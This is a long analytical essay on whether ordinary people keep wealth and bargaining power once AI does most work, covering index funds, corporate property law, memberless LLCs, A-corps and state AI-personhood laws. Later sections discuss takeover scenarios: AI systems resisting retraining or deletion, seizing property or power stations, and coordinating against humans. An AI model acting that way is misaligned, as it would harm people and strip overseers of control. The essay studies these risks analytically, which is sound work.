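An index fund copies the market. In Blume and Easley's example, the price of a bet on the event equals the traders' average belief, weighted by their wealth. In each round, a trader's share of wealth is multiplied by the probability she bets on divided by that price. If she divides her money in proportion to market prices, this factor is 1 whatever happens. Similarly, someone who owns a thousandth of every company still owns a thousandth of the total after any boom or crash, without forecasting anything.

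Buying a piece of everything is the best answer to the worry that AIs will invest better than people, because it needs no skill. But Beren argues that people can't do it. Ordinary index funds follow large established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones. Outsiders can barely invest in most start-ups, except perhaps through a pension fund that invests in a venture capital fund, and the intermediaries take fees. Some of the best businesses need so little outside money that their founders never have to sell much of them.

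Private companies now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000, according to Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality after full automation, *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). Suppose a woman owns, through a fund, a thousandth of every listed company and no part of any private one. If private companies grow by 12 per cent a year and listed ones by 6 per cent, her share of all corporate capital falls by about 12 per cent in ten years. Her fund can buy shares in the private companies when they list, but the price will already include their early growth.

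*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board economist's paper generated largely by AI agents, models the problem in the case of AI. Households can buy stock in listed AI companies, but they cannot buy founders' stakes, shares in companies that have not yet listed, or shares in companies that don't yet exist. In the paper's main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50 per cent but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 per cent less than before. Listed AI stocks offset part of this loss, so investors who want that insurance bid up their price. If the chance of such a leap is 1 per cent in each period, AI stocks cost roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends as other stocks.

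Chen's model also covers people whose main asset is their ability to work. Nobody can exchange a future salary for a share of the whole economy, so a worker who puts all her savings into a perfect index fund still ends up with a smaller share of wealth if AI replaces her.

An index fund also doesn't help people who have to spend a larger share of their wealth than others do. If two owners hold identical assets, and one spends 3 per cent of her wealth each year while the other spends 0.5 per cent, the first owner's wealth halves relative to the second's in about 27 years. Because people have to eat, a retired couple living on their savings will lose share to a billionaire who reinvests almost everything, and would lose it to an AI system that had no household to feed.

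### Who gains what people lose

All these mechanisms reduce ordinary people's share of wealth only if someone else accumulates what they lose. If households lose only to one another, the losses cancel out across the group, even if a few families do badly. The winners could be AI systems that own property, firms that AI systems run, or a small number of rich humans. These cases would have quite different consequences, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

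Beren's comparison fits best if AI systems own property, since his industrialists kept what they earned. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves. The law currently gives AI systems no property rights, and the agents in Anthropic's experimental markets traded goods that belonged to its employees. Beren sees little direct economic incentive to build independent agents, because controllable ones are more useful to whoever pays for them. He expects independent agents to arise through mistakes, hostile people or companies gradually giving their systems more freedom.

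A firm run by AI can still have human owners, who are entitled to its profits. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes corporations of this type. It mentions that wealth might leave these firms if an owner finds it profitable to pay the AI a salary by letting it use some of the firm's assets for its own goals. The remaining gains go to shareholders, unless managers keep too much for themselves. The proposal does not prevent inequality, but governments could still tax and redistribute the profits in the usual ways.

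The evidence that rich humans are gaining is much better. Federal Reserve data show that the wealth of the richest 0.1 per cent of American households more than doubled between the end of 2019 and mid-2026, from $13.4 trillion to nearly $28 trillion (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*). The average household in this group has about $204 million, 7.7 times the average for the rest of the top 1 per cent. That ratio is the highest since the series began in 1989. About $10 trillion of the group's gain came from stocks and mutual funds (Ensign and Lahart, 2026, *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich*).

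Access to private companies also seems to matter. Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026), in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality*, simulated what would have happened if rich individuals had not earned unusually high returns on young private companies. They estimate that those returns account for 26 per cent of the growth in the wealth share of the richest 0.5 per cent between 2010 and 2022. This directly supports the claim that people who can't buy into new companies lose ground to people who can.

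Since 2019, the wealth of the bottom half of Americans has grown faster in percentage terms than that of any other group, Ensign and Lahart report, because house prices rose and the government sent out pandemic relief. These figures do not show the poor steadily losing wealth, but the bottom half still holds only about $4 trillion, and the top 0.1% gained more than three times that amount.

The figures also don't show that AI caused the concentration. The economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that the Federal Reserve assumes every group holds the same mix of stocks, so its data can't show who owns the AI companies. The households in the top 0.1% also change from one quarter to the next. Zwick suspects that the widening gap reflects recent economic shocks more than a deep change in the economy. Nobody has traced any of the concentration to bad advice or weak bargaining agents, and the rich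 gained mainly because they already owned the assets that rose in price.

Trammell and Patel expect the concentration to go much further once AI can do all work. They cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth were in the same index fund, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. They expect even greater inequality, because housing makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. The rich also save more and earn higher returns.

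In Beren's account, incumbents lose their share of wealth because newcomers keep what they make. Trammell and Patel reach almost the opposite conclusion. In the past, founders of new companies made fortunes that did not all go to the biggest existing investors, which slowed the concentration of wealth from one generation to the next. Trammell and Patel think this will stop when the entrepreneurs are themselves capital that people own and can leave to their children. Under their assumptions, the newcomers work for the richest incumbents.

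In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi objects that Trammell and Patel assume humans will remain the main holders of capital and will invest sensibly even when AI systems outthink them. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, commenting under the essay, cited Beren in arguing that AI systems would probably end up owning the capital, and added that the human share would fall to roughly zero.

The disagreement depends on whether AI systems will own property or only be property, and so far they are only property. If that continues, the human share of wealth will stay at 100 per cent, but small losses could still leave most people with very little leverage, since holding out against a richer buyer is no easier when the buyer is human.

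## Whether corporate and institutional holdings need strong protection

A woman who owns a thousandth of every listed company owns shares in the companies, and the companies own the factories. A rule against taking her shares would not protect the factories unless it also covered company property.

Radin (1988) argued in *The Liberal Conception of Property* that corporate property has very little claim to special protection. She wrote that a profit-maximising corporation "should ethically be treated as indifferent" between assets worth a given sum and the same sum in cash or securities. In the same passage, which Clark quotes at length, she concluded that minimum wages, safety rules and collective bargaining are not takings of an employer's property, because they protect something personal, the worker's relation to her work, at the expense of something fungible. By contrast, she thought a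 government that made resident homeowners sell to a corporation might well be taking property in the constitutional sense.

Clark's main counterexample is Radio Row, a district of small electronics shops in Manhattan that the Port Authority condemned to make room for the World Trade Center. The shopkeepers marched through the neighbourhood with a coffin labelled "Here Lies Mr. Small Businessman". Clark takes the protest seriously because people build businesses over decades, work in them with their families and hope to leave them to their children. She thinks the planners should have spared more of the shops, or at least paid generously for the owners to relocate.

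Lawrence Wien, who owned the Empire State Building, fought the same project because he feared that taller towers would reduce the rents he could charge, and he bought a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times*. According to Clark, New Yorkers who lived through the dispute remember the shopkeepers and not Wien, and she reads this as evidence that people recognise attachment to a business.

Under the leverage argument, Wien's property matters as much as the shopkeepers', since his motive was financial and he could afford a full-page advertisement. Under the same argument, a beloved shop that barely covers its costs matters little. If Clark is right, developers should add family businesses to the list of things that AI systems respect. That list would still omit pension funds and listed companies, which hold far more of the wealth that can pay for a long dispute.

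### Why it is not enough to protect shares

Suppose a bus company is worth $100 million as a working business. Its buses, depots and land would sell for only $60 million separately, because someone who buys a depot does not get the routes, the trained drivers or the regular passengers. The $40 million difference is the company's going-concern value.

The company has 10 million shares, worth $10 each. Suppose AI systems may not take anyone's shares without consent, but may take a company's assets at the market price. Buyers take the buses and depots one at a time and pay $60 million in total. Every shareholder still has all her shares, but each share is now worth $6. The company received the market price for everything it lost, which by Radin's standard should fully compensate it.

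The shareholders' votes have also changed in value, because the shareholders now choose who looks after $60 million in a bank account instead of who runs the buses. They could start another bus company with the money, but only if somebody will sell them depots.

A buyer could also profit just by threatening to take an asset. If the buses cannot run without a certain depot, the company would pay up to $40 million to stop him from taking it. A company that holds only government bonds does not have this weakness, because it can replace whatever a buyer takes. The case for protecting company property is therefore strongest for working businesses, whose assets are worth much more together than separately.

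### Entity shielding

The law already gives company property strong protection against one group, the personal creditors of the company's owners. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006), in *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, call this entity shielding and distinguish three degrees of it. Entity shielding is the reverse of limited liability, which protects the owners' personal property from the company's creditors.

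- **Weak.** The firm's own creditors get paid first, but an owner's personal creditors may then claim her part of what is left. American general partnerships work this way.
- **Strong.** In addition, neither an owner nor her creditors can force the firm to pay out her part. If a shareholder goes bankrupt, her creditors can take her shares but not the company's machines.
- **Complete.** Personal creditors have no claim on the organisation's assets at all. Charitable trusts and nonprofit corporations have this protection.

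The difference between weak and strong protection matters because a firm can be worth more as a going concern than in pieces. Suppose five equal partners own a firm worth $10 million as a business and $6 million in pieces. One of them goes bankrupt owing a bank $3 million. If the bank can force a liquidation, it will collect her fifth of the proceeds, $1.2 million. The other four will each receive $1.2 million for a stake that was worth $2 million, a loss of $3.2 million between them. The bank can therefore press them for the full $3 million, even though liquidation would bring it only $1.2 million. *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000) gives this danger of hold-up as one reason why most modern firms have strong protection.

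Owners could not easily create the same protection by contract. Each would have to persuade every personal lender to give up any claim on the firm. A lender who agreed would charge that owner more, while all the owners would benefit, so each would be tempted to leave the clause out. Hansmann and his co-authors argue that firms have often prospered without limited liability, but that large modern firms without entity shielding are almost unknown. Ricks (2016), in *Organizational Law As Commitment Device*, describes this emphasis on creditors as the dominant view among scholars of business law, though his title suggests a different view.

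Entity shielding partly protects people from the losses that AI agents and fraud can cause them individually. If a union member loses her savings to a fake investment platform, then borrows money and loses that too, her creditors have no claim on the strike fund. But the shielding works only against members' creditors, so it does not prevent a forced purchase of the fund's investments or a bad deal by the union's treasurer.

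### Money that belongs to a group

Unions, churches, universities and tribal governments often own money that no individual member could claim. Suppose 10,000 tenants each have $500, and a lawsuit against their landlord would cost $2 million. None can afford to sue alone. If each puts $300 into an association, it has $3 million and the landlord has to take it seriously. An AI adviser acting for the landlord could persuade many tenants one by one that they would rather have their $300 back, but this doesn't help him if the association's rules forbid withdrawals.

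Much of this money is fungible. A congregation's church building might count as personal in Radin's sense, but its bond portfolio would not. If a system protected only the building and the congregation lost its portfolio, it could still meet but could no longer pay a lawyer, support members who lost their jobs or run a school. Some business corporations also hold property for a community, as Alaska Native corporations do.

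A ban on withdrawals stops members from taking their money away from leaders who waste it. Union officers and university trustees decide how to use their institution's leverage, and they sometimes use it against the people the institution is supposed to serve. Strong protection for the fund helps members only if they can replace these leaders.

### One pension saver's claim

Most people who own part of a large company do so through a pension or investment fund. For example, a woman might have $100,000 in a pension fund that has hired an asset manager, and the manager has bought shares in hundreds of companies. One of those companies has 100 million shares worth $50 each. Her part of the holding is four shares, or $200, while the manager holds 8 million shares for all its clients together.

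She can lose value and votes at every stage.

A fund fee of 0.5 per cent a year takes about 14 per cent of a worker's savings over 30 years. She normally cannot vote the fund's shares, because they are not in her name. If her employer promised her a fixed pension instead, she owns none of the investments and does not share in their growth.

Her four votes would make no difference, but the manager's 8 per cent could decide a close board election. The manager usually casts those votes under a single policy for all its clients. If the manager starts to follow an AI system's advice, the system's developer gains influence over the votes of millions of savers without anyone buying or selling a share.

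The company's directors might issue 25 million new shares to an outside investor at $25, half the market price. The company would then be worth $5.625 billion, or $45 for each of its 125 million shares. Her holding would fall from $200 to $180. The new investor would have 20 per cent of the votes, and the manager's portion would fall from 8 to 6.4 per cent.

If buyers can take a company's factories at an official price, a shareholder loses her part of the company's value as an operating business, as the bus company's shareholders did.

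Her pension account shows the same number of units throughout, and someone with authority agreed to each step except the last. A rule that protected only her own account would therefore prevent none of these losses. Protecting her wealth would require AI systems to respect the property of the fund and the companies, and the people who act for her at each stage to be loyal.

### Who controls company property now

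The case against strong protection starts from the same chain, because the savers at the end of it have little control. Someone with four shares in each of 500 companies has no reason to study any of them, while a company's managers work on it full time. Even a large asset manager with stakes in thousands of companies can give each only brief attention. Shareholders can sometimes remove a disastrous board, but they rarely direct the business. Strong protection for a company's property therefore mostly protects its managers' power, and it may shield bad managers from buyers who would run the business better.

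Even so, weak protection would transfer the assets to whoever could pay the official price, rather than give control back to savers. A saver who now has a weak claim on a company's managers would then have no claim on the people who control its former factories.

Radin's examples, minimum wage and collective bargaining laws, point to a more serious difficulty. They increase workers' leverage by restricting what employers can do with their property. If company property had strong protection against every other interest, courts might treat these laws as takings. Many people would then lose more as workers than they gained as shareholders, especially in the poorer half of American households, which own very few shares.

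This objection is much weaker against the six-step argument, which concerns transfers that AI systems bring about. The argument requires only that an AI system get a company's consent before taking its assets for a private buyer, so legislatures could regulate and tax companies exactly as they do now. A developer could build the distinction between private transfers and government action into a system, but it would be difficult to maintain if AI systems also drafted the regulations or collected the taxes.

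### Companies with no human members

A rule that protects every company also protects companies that no human runs. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued for more than a decade that American law already makes such companies possible. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) starts from the premise that Bitcoin lets a program hold and send money without a bank account. The software behind a network of vending machines could keep and spend its revenue without any person controlling the money. But it would still lack a legal identity with which to sign contracts and own other property.

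Bayern found one in the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of American business whose owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement. His method, set out in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), has four steps.

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain piece of software decides.
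3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it needs, to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The company can now own a house, hire people and sue, and it has no members. It still has to obey the law, and a state could try to dissolve it. The software would also need a way to hire a lawyer, or the company would lose every case by default.

The legal scholar Matthew Scherer objects to the fourth step. Many statutes define an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, or are written on the assumption that members or managers run it, so he thinks a company without members stops being an LLC. Bayern replies that such definitions do not override a statute's working rules. New York's law contains the definition Scherer relies on, but it also lists circumstances in which an LLC survives the loss of its last member. Virginia's law mentions companies that begin with no members.

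Bayern also describes ways to reach the same result without the disputed step. A founder could set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and leave both. Delaware forbids this kind of circular voting in ordinary corporations, but most LLC statutes do not. Or the founder could pay 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. If 20 have promised in advance to vote against everything, no proposal can get more than 980 votes, so the members cannot change anything.

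Scherer's reading may well prevail in some states. But states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that created it, so Bayern needs only one state to accept his reading. Operating agreements are also private, so such companies are hard to find.

If the method works, these companies would benefit more than most from entity shielding. They would have no owners whose creditors could make a claim, so their assets would be about as secure as a charity's, and they would have nobody to pay dividends to. A charity has no owners either, but its trustees decide how to use its property, whereas no human would own or control what these companies accumulated. If AI systems had to respect the companies' holdings as strictly as a pension fund's, that protection would help the companies keep them.

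### A-corps and the disempowerment objection

*How to Count AIs* proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company run by AI but always owned by humans. It is meant to let courts work out who is responsible when thousands of short-lived copies of AI systems act together. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key that lets it spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. It could issue limited permissions to other systems, such as authority to buy things for up to $100. A public register would name the human owners, who could lose what they had invested but usually no more. The proposal would eventually require every AI system that takes significant actions in public to do so through an A-corp.

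The proposal responds to the objection that A-corps would grow rich and gradually disempower humanity. Without A-corps, the profits of automation may well go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Such a tax might do less harm to the economy than a tax on people, because AI systems may have no wish to swap work for leisure. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical industries, or let them grow only as they build a record of trustworthy behaviour.

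This is a reasonable answer for A-corps that remain visible and have human owners, and the question of what the alternative would be is a fair one. But every remedy in the answer depends on the state's power to override the A-corp's property rights. A-corps would need strong protection against other private parties, so that people could do business with them, but weak protection against the government. The answer also assumes that voters will still be able to use that power after A-corps control much of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues, who raised this objection, doubt that they will.

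Human ownership also guarantees less control than it seems to. Because the AI manager holds the key, the owner might make no decisions for years. She would still have real power, since she could pay herself the A-corp's assets as dividends and close it down, but she would need to understand the business well enough to know when to do that.

### Current American law

American states have begun to pass laws on AI personhood, mostly to deny it. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in April 2026. The Oklahoma House had passed its own bill a month earlier by 94 to 2.

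AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* describes newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that would bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office. The Ohio bill, as introduced, forbids AI systems to serve as an officer, director or manager, and a summary of the Missouri House's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* describes a similar ban.

A law that only denies personhood to AI probably does not cover Bayern's companies. In his scheme, the LLC is the legal person and the software owns nothing. The Ohio bill's definition of "person" still includes any entity that state law recognises as one. The bill's ban on AI managers is more likely to cover these companies, because a court might decide that software which makes all of a company's decisions is its manager, whatever the operating agreement calls it. But Ohio would still have to decide how to treat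 a company from a state with no such ban.

*How to Count AIs* notes that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, while Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that govern themselves through a "consensus algorithm". Tennessee therefore denies personhood to AI systems but grants it to some organisations that run on software. Many states let people form an LLC without naming its owners, and the federal government has exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting who owns them. Under these rules, an AI system trying to protect only human-owned companies would often be unable to tell which those were.

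### Three ways to tell the cases apart

A developer who wants AI systems to respect a pension fund's property, but not a memberless company's, needs a test that separates them. One test is human beneficial ownership, which means that people ultimately receive the profits, whoever the registered owner is. Another is effective human control, which means that people make the important decisions. A third is the organisation's purpose, which would favour unions, churches and universities over businesses. The table applies each test to the same six organisations.

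| Organisation | Human beneficial ownership | Effective human control | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company that pension funds own | Passes | Passes, unless managers defer to software | Fails |
| University or union | Fails, as nobody owns it | Passes | Passes |
| A-corp with a human owner | Passes | Fails | Usually fails |
| LLC with 1,000 powerless members | Passes on paper | Fails | Depends on its stated purpose |
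| LLC with no members | Fails | Fails | Depends on its stated purpose |
| Billionaire's investment company | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The ownership test fails for the institutions that most need protection. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that charities, nonprofit corporations and cities serve beneficiaries who lack an owner's rights to profits and control. A university's students do not own its endowment, so an AI system applying this test could treat the endowment as belonging to nobody. A developer could add an exception for charities, but the founder of a memberless company could then claim the exception by calling the company a charity.

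Control is closer to what leverage requires, since a group can refuse an offer only if somebody in it can say no. But control comes in degrees. Oxford Law Blogs (2016) warned that software might become so useful that managers grow complacent and leave it in charge in practice, so that only its programmers have any real influence. A board that meets for two hours a month and approves everything an AI system suggests has legal control of the company but very little effective control. Yet a strict test of effective control would also remove protection from a retired couple who sensibly let an AI agent manage the family company, just when they depended most on the agent.

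The purpose test protects the strike fund and the church but leaves out ordinary companies, which hold much of what pension savers own. Somebody must also decide which purposes deserve protection. Radin faced the same problem when she excluded the capitalist who lives for her empire, and Clark asks whether the law should dismiss ego and ambition, which also drive architects and scientists. A developer who made such judgements for every organisation would have a great deal of political power. Purposes are also easy to fake, because an operating agreement can say that a company exists to relieve poverty while leaving its software to decide how.

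A narrower version of the control test might avoid the worst of these errors. An organisation would pass if identifiable people could replace whoever runs it and redirect its assets without the software's agreement, even if they have never tried. Shareholders can do this in a listed company, as can trustees or elected officers in most universities and unions. An A-corp would pass if its owner could close it down. The LLC with 1,000 members would fail, because people hold only 980 votes and would need 990.

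A company whose owners can intervene still passes the narrower test, even if they rely on its software to know when they should. The billionaire's investment company also passes, because the test only separates property that people can control from property that nobody can. It does nothing to spread that control more widely.

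## Whether ownership would still count once human labour is not needed

A shareholder's claim depends on other people upholding it. If her broker refuses to return her shares, she needs a judge to rule for her and officers to carry out the ruling. A pension fund or a bus company needs the same enforcement, whichever legal rule protects its property. Few owners could defend much by themselves, so their bargaining power depends on whether the people who enforce property rights keep doing so, and on what happens if machines take over that work.

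### Who enforces a title now

Officials enforce the law largely because they expect everyone else to. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe law as a set of shared expectations that coordinates millions of people. A judge who ignored the law would face penalties and be unlikely to change who owns what across the country. A society can rewrite its rules, but doing so takes time and effort.

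Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay on what should follow artificial general intelligence, point out that when one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect organise against him. Their taxes fund the courts and police that make him pay, and they keep paying because the same courts and police would punish anyone who stopped.

Soldiers matter because they can refuse orders, as David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If someone announced on the radio today that he was the new president, people could call soldiers they knew and ask whether it was true. Nobody could check this way if a few administrators controlled a robot army, and the administrators would not have to persuade any troops.

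Owners also share an interest in secure titles. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. They could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing. The seizure would bring other Americans only about $3,000 each, which a small fall in the value of their own property could wipe out.

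Assadi's main historical example is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain between 1918 and 1921. In his podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't account for the whole collapse.

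### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have served their people largely because they needed those people. A state that wanted a productive economy had to educate its workers, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken these dependencies as it takes over producing taxable income, policing and drafting laws.

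Suppose a government raises $80 of every $100 of revenue from people's work. A general strike would soon ruin it. If AI companies come to pay $95 of every $100, and machines keep the police and the army running, a strike by everyone else would cost the government at most $5 of every $100. The government may still treat its citizens well, but it would no longer lose much by treating them badly.

The closest existing cases are rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. These governments can ignore most people while they buy the loyalty of elites and the military. Oil money has not had this effect in Norway, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still depends on its workers, so it is weak evidence about a country that needs no workers.

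A government that stopped caring about human owners could undermine their ownership without confiscating anything, by letting their lawsuits drag on for years or raising taxes on their property. Duvenaud notes that people already defend property taxes for pushing older owners out of houses larger than they need. He imagines a much later economy in which an acre of land could support millions of digital minds, and other people and machines regard a family that keeps the acre for itself as "criminally decadent". The family's land would then be only weakly protected.

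Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in the economy, politics and culture worsen one another, so voters may not rescue people who have lost their wages, and public opinion may not restrain a bad government. If people whom AI has put out of work depend on state support, the state gains leverage over them. Companies that grow rich from automation can lobby against limits on it, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing policy and public attitudes. The people who might object would also get more of their news and advice from AI systems, which those companies or the government may control.

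Competition between countries could make this worse. Duvenaud expects states that keep humans involved in important decisions to fall behind those that don't. He also worries that if everyone lived on government payments, each group could get richer only by campaigning for a larger payment. Governments would then face constant pressure, which would give them a reason to reduce their citizens' power.

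These are forecasts, and Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not collect a small rent forever. Keeping them alive might be very cheap. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, guesses that such scenarios are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerge, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might give them more effective control over their situation. Some warning signs would be easy to see because public accounts show how much revenue comes from wages. But a response works best while the government still needs the people who demand it.

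### Pensioners and others who do not work

Retired people are a hopeful comparison, since many of them live comfortably on savings, pensions and investments. The rest of society could easily overpower any one of them and take everything, but the law protects them and few worry about it. If AI systems did all the work, everyone might live the same way, using income from land, companies and shares to buy what those systems produce.

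Trammell and Ho point out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people, whose labour employers value little. They say no law of nature prevents these transfers from continuing indefinitely.

This is good evidence that a person does not have to be useful to keep her rights and her income, but weaker evidence about a population in which nobody is useful. Pensioners share a state with nurses, engineers and soldiers, many of whom have elderly parents and nearly all of whom expect to grow old, so a government that stopped paying pensions would anger workers it needs. Adults who have never been able to work are a harder test than pensioners, who paid taxes for decades. Rich countries support these adults too, but any worker could become disabled, and disabled people have relatives who work and vote.

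Trammell and Ho take this reply seriously. They note that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because cities and literacy made it easier for workers to strike. If those conditions disappear, democracy may eventually disappear too.

Still, support for people who can't work also rests on affection, habit and law, which would not disappear as soon as human labour was no longer needed. The first generation without work would begin with functioning courts and elections, and with officials who grew up expecting to obey them. The comparison with retirees is therefore most convincing for the early years and becomes less convincing as machines replace those officials.

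### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein start from a more dangerous situation, in which AI systems have goals that people don't share. Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property, and the developer may retrain or delete it. Such a system therefore has a reason to resist, and its owner has a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. An "attack" is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including a shutdown.

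| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Only the order of the numbers matters. If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. AIs therefore do better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same holds for humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

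A law against deleting AI systems would not reliably help. Suppose humans could still make AIs work for them but had to treat them better, and this moved 1,500 of the 5,000 prize for a one-sided attack to the AIs. AIs would then prefer to obey, because they would get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by fighting. But if the prize were 3,999, no such transfer would work. AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AIs alone. AIs would also have reason to doubt a promise of better treatment, because humans would lose something by keeping it.

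Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A court could enforce a contract to trade computing time for a vaccine, but not a treaty between humans and AIs, because the winner of a war would leave nobody to sue. In their model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

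| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs trade** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side should now trade if it expects the other to trade, but it should still attack if it expects an attack, so peace requires some trust. The new game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would itself build trust, by showing that humans expect to gain more from trade than from war.

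The model leaves out discounting, the tendency to value a gain less the later it comes. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were necessary, but it can matter more than that. If a gain due at the next trade is worth a fraction δ of the same gain today, endless trades are worth

3 / (1 − δ)

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With a trade every day, that condition holds as long as a year's delay reduces the value of a gain by less than about 20 per cent. With a trade every month, the limit is about 0.7 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that peace depends on how valuable and frequent the trades are, and not only on how long they continue.

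The model also works only if people have something to sell. AIs may keep the peace for a time because they want to buy land or computers that people own, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this reason ends once AIs have bought what they want. If people leased their property instead, the payments would continue, but an AI would then be paying every year for something it might be able to seize once. Salib and Goldstein say that in the long run, people's safety depends on their labour.

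Labour could keep its value even if AIs did every job better. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to work. But if it is short of energy, which people also need, it has a reason to seize the power stations and let people starve.

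The model treats humanity as one player, so it also does not distinguish between humans who keep their property and humans who lose it. Humans and AIs could be at peace even if a few people did all the trading and everyone else had nothing to withhold.

### Why AI owners might defend human titles

Assadi's version doesn't require anyone to buy human labour, because people could live entirely on rent, interest and dividends. He argues that if AIs also earned wages and owned property, they would depend on the same system of titles, and an attack on human owners would make every other owner less secure.

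He asked Filan to imagine three grades of AI, the weakest only a little more useful than a human. If the stronger grades seized human property, the weakest would expect to lose its own once newer models made it obsolete. Even an AI that never expected to become obsolete might employ or trade with weaker ones, which could strike or demand higher wages.

This deterrent works only if seizing people's property would destroy at least as large a share of all wealth as people own. Suppose AIs own 90 per cent of all wealth and people own 10 per cent. If AIs could take the human part without doing any damage, their holdings would rise from 90 to 100. If the seizure frightened other owners so badly that 15 per cent of all wealth disappeared, AIs would end up with 85.

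This suggests that people are safer when they own less, provided that seizing their property would still alarm other owners. If people owned 1 per cent of all wealth, AIs would lose more than they gained from a seizure that destroyed only 2 per cent of the total. But other owners could easily treat a tiny group that plays no part in production as a special case.

The calculation also treats AIs as if they decided together. Duvenaud compares people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. The whole jungle can be cleared without anyone deciding to clear it all, because whoever lives next to it gains by taking the next piece. Similarly, an AI that takes one family's land keeps all of the land and bears almost none of the damage to confidence in property, so somebody still has to stop it.

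### Whether AIs could exclude humans alone

Filan's main objection was that AIs might agree to take property only from those who produce nothing, which would leave every working AI secure. Assadi replied that any AI that expects to become obsolete, or wants to retire, should fear such a rule. Filan suggested that engineers might be able to upgrade old AIs in ways that don't work on human brains. AIs could then expect to stay useful, and only humans would be permanently unproductive. Assadi thought it might be possible to upgrade people too, but neither had evidence about this.

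AIs that own property would also need some assurance that the exception would stay narrow. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement would design together to enforce it. A reliable treaty bot could assure them that the seizures would stop with humans, which would remove the fear his argument depends on. He doubts that such bots would be fully reliable, because one party might hide a weakness in the design that a less skilled party might miss. He concedes that his argument fails if AIs coordinate perfectly, or if one AI becomes so powerful that no other matters. At the start of 2026 he put the chance of sudden, self-accelerating software progress, which could produce such an AI, at 5 to 10 per cent.

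Assadi's view has some historical support. Amazon understands contracts and logistics far better than a beach ice cream seller, but it doesn't take the seller's cart. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands through British rule and lost them only in 1948. Assadi's clearest case of people losing everything to takers who benefited from it is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where a much more powerful society suddenly met people with whom it shared no legal system. He therefore expects people to be safer if AIs join the economy gradually.

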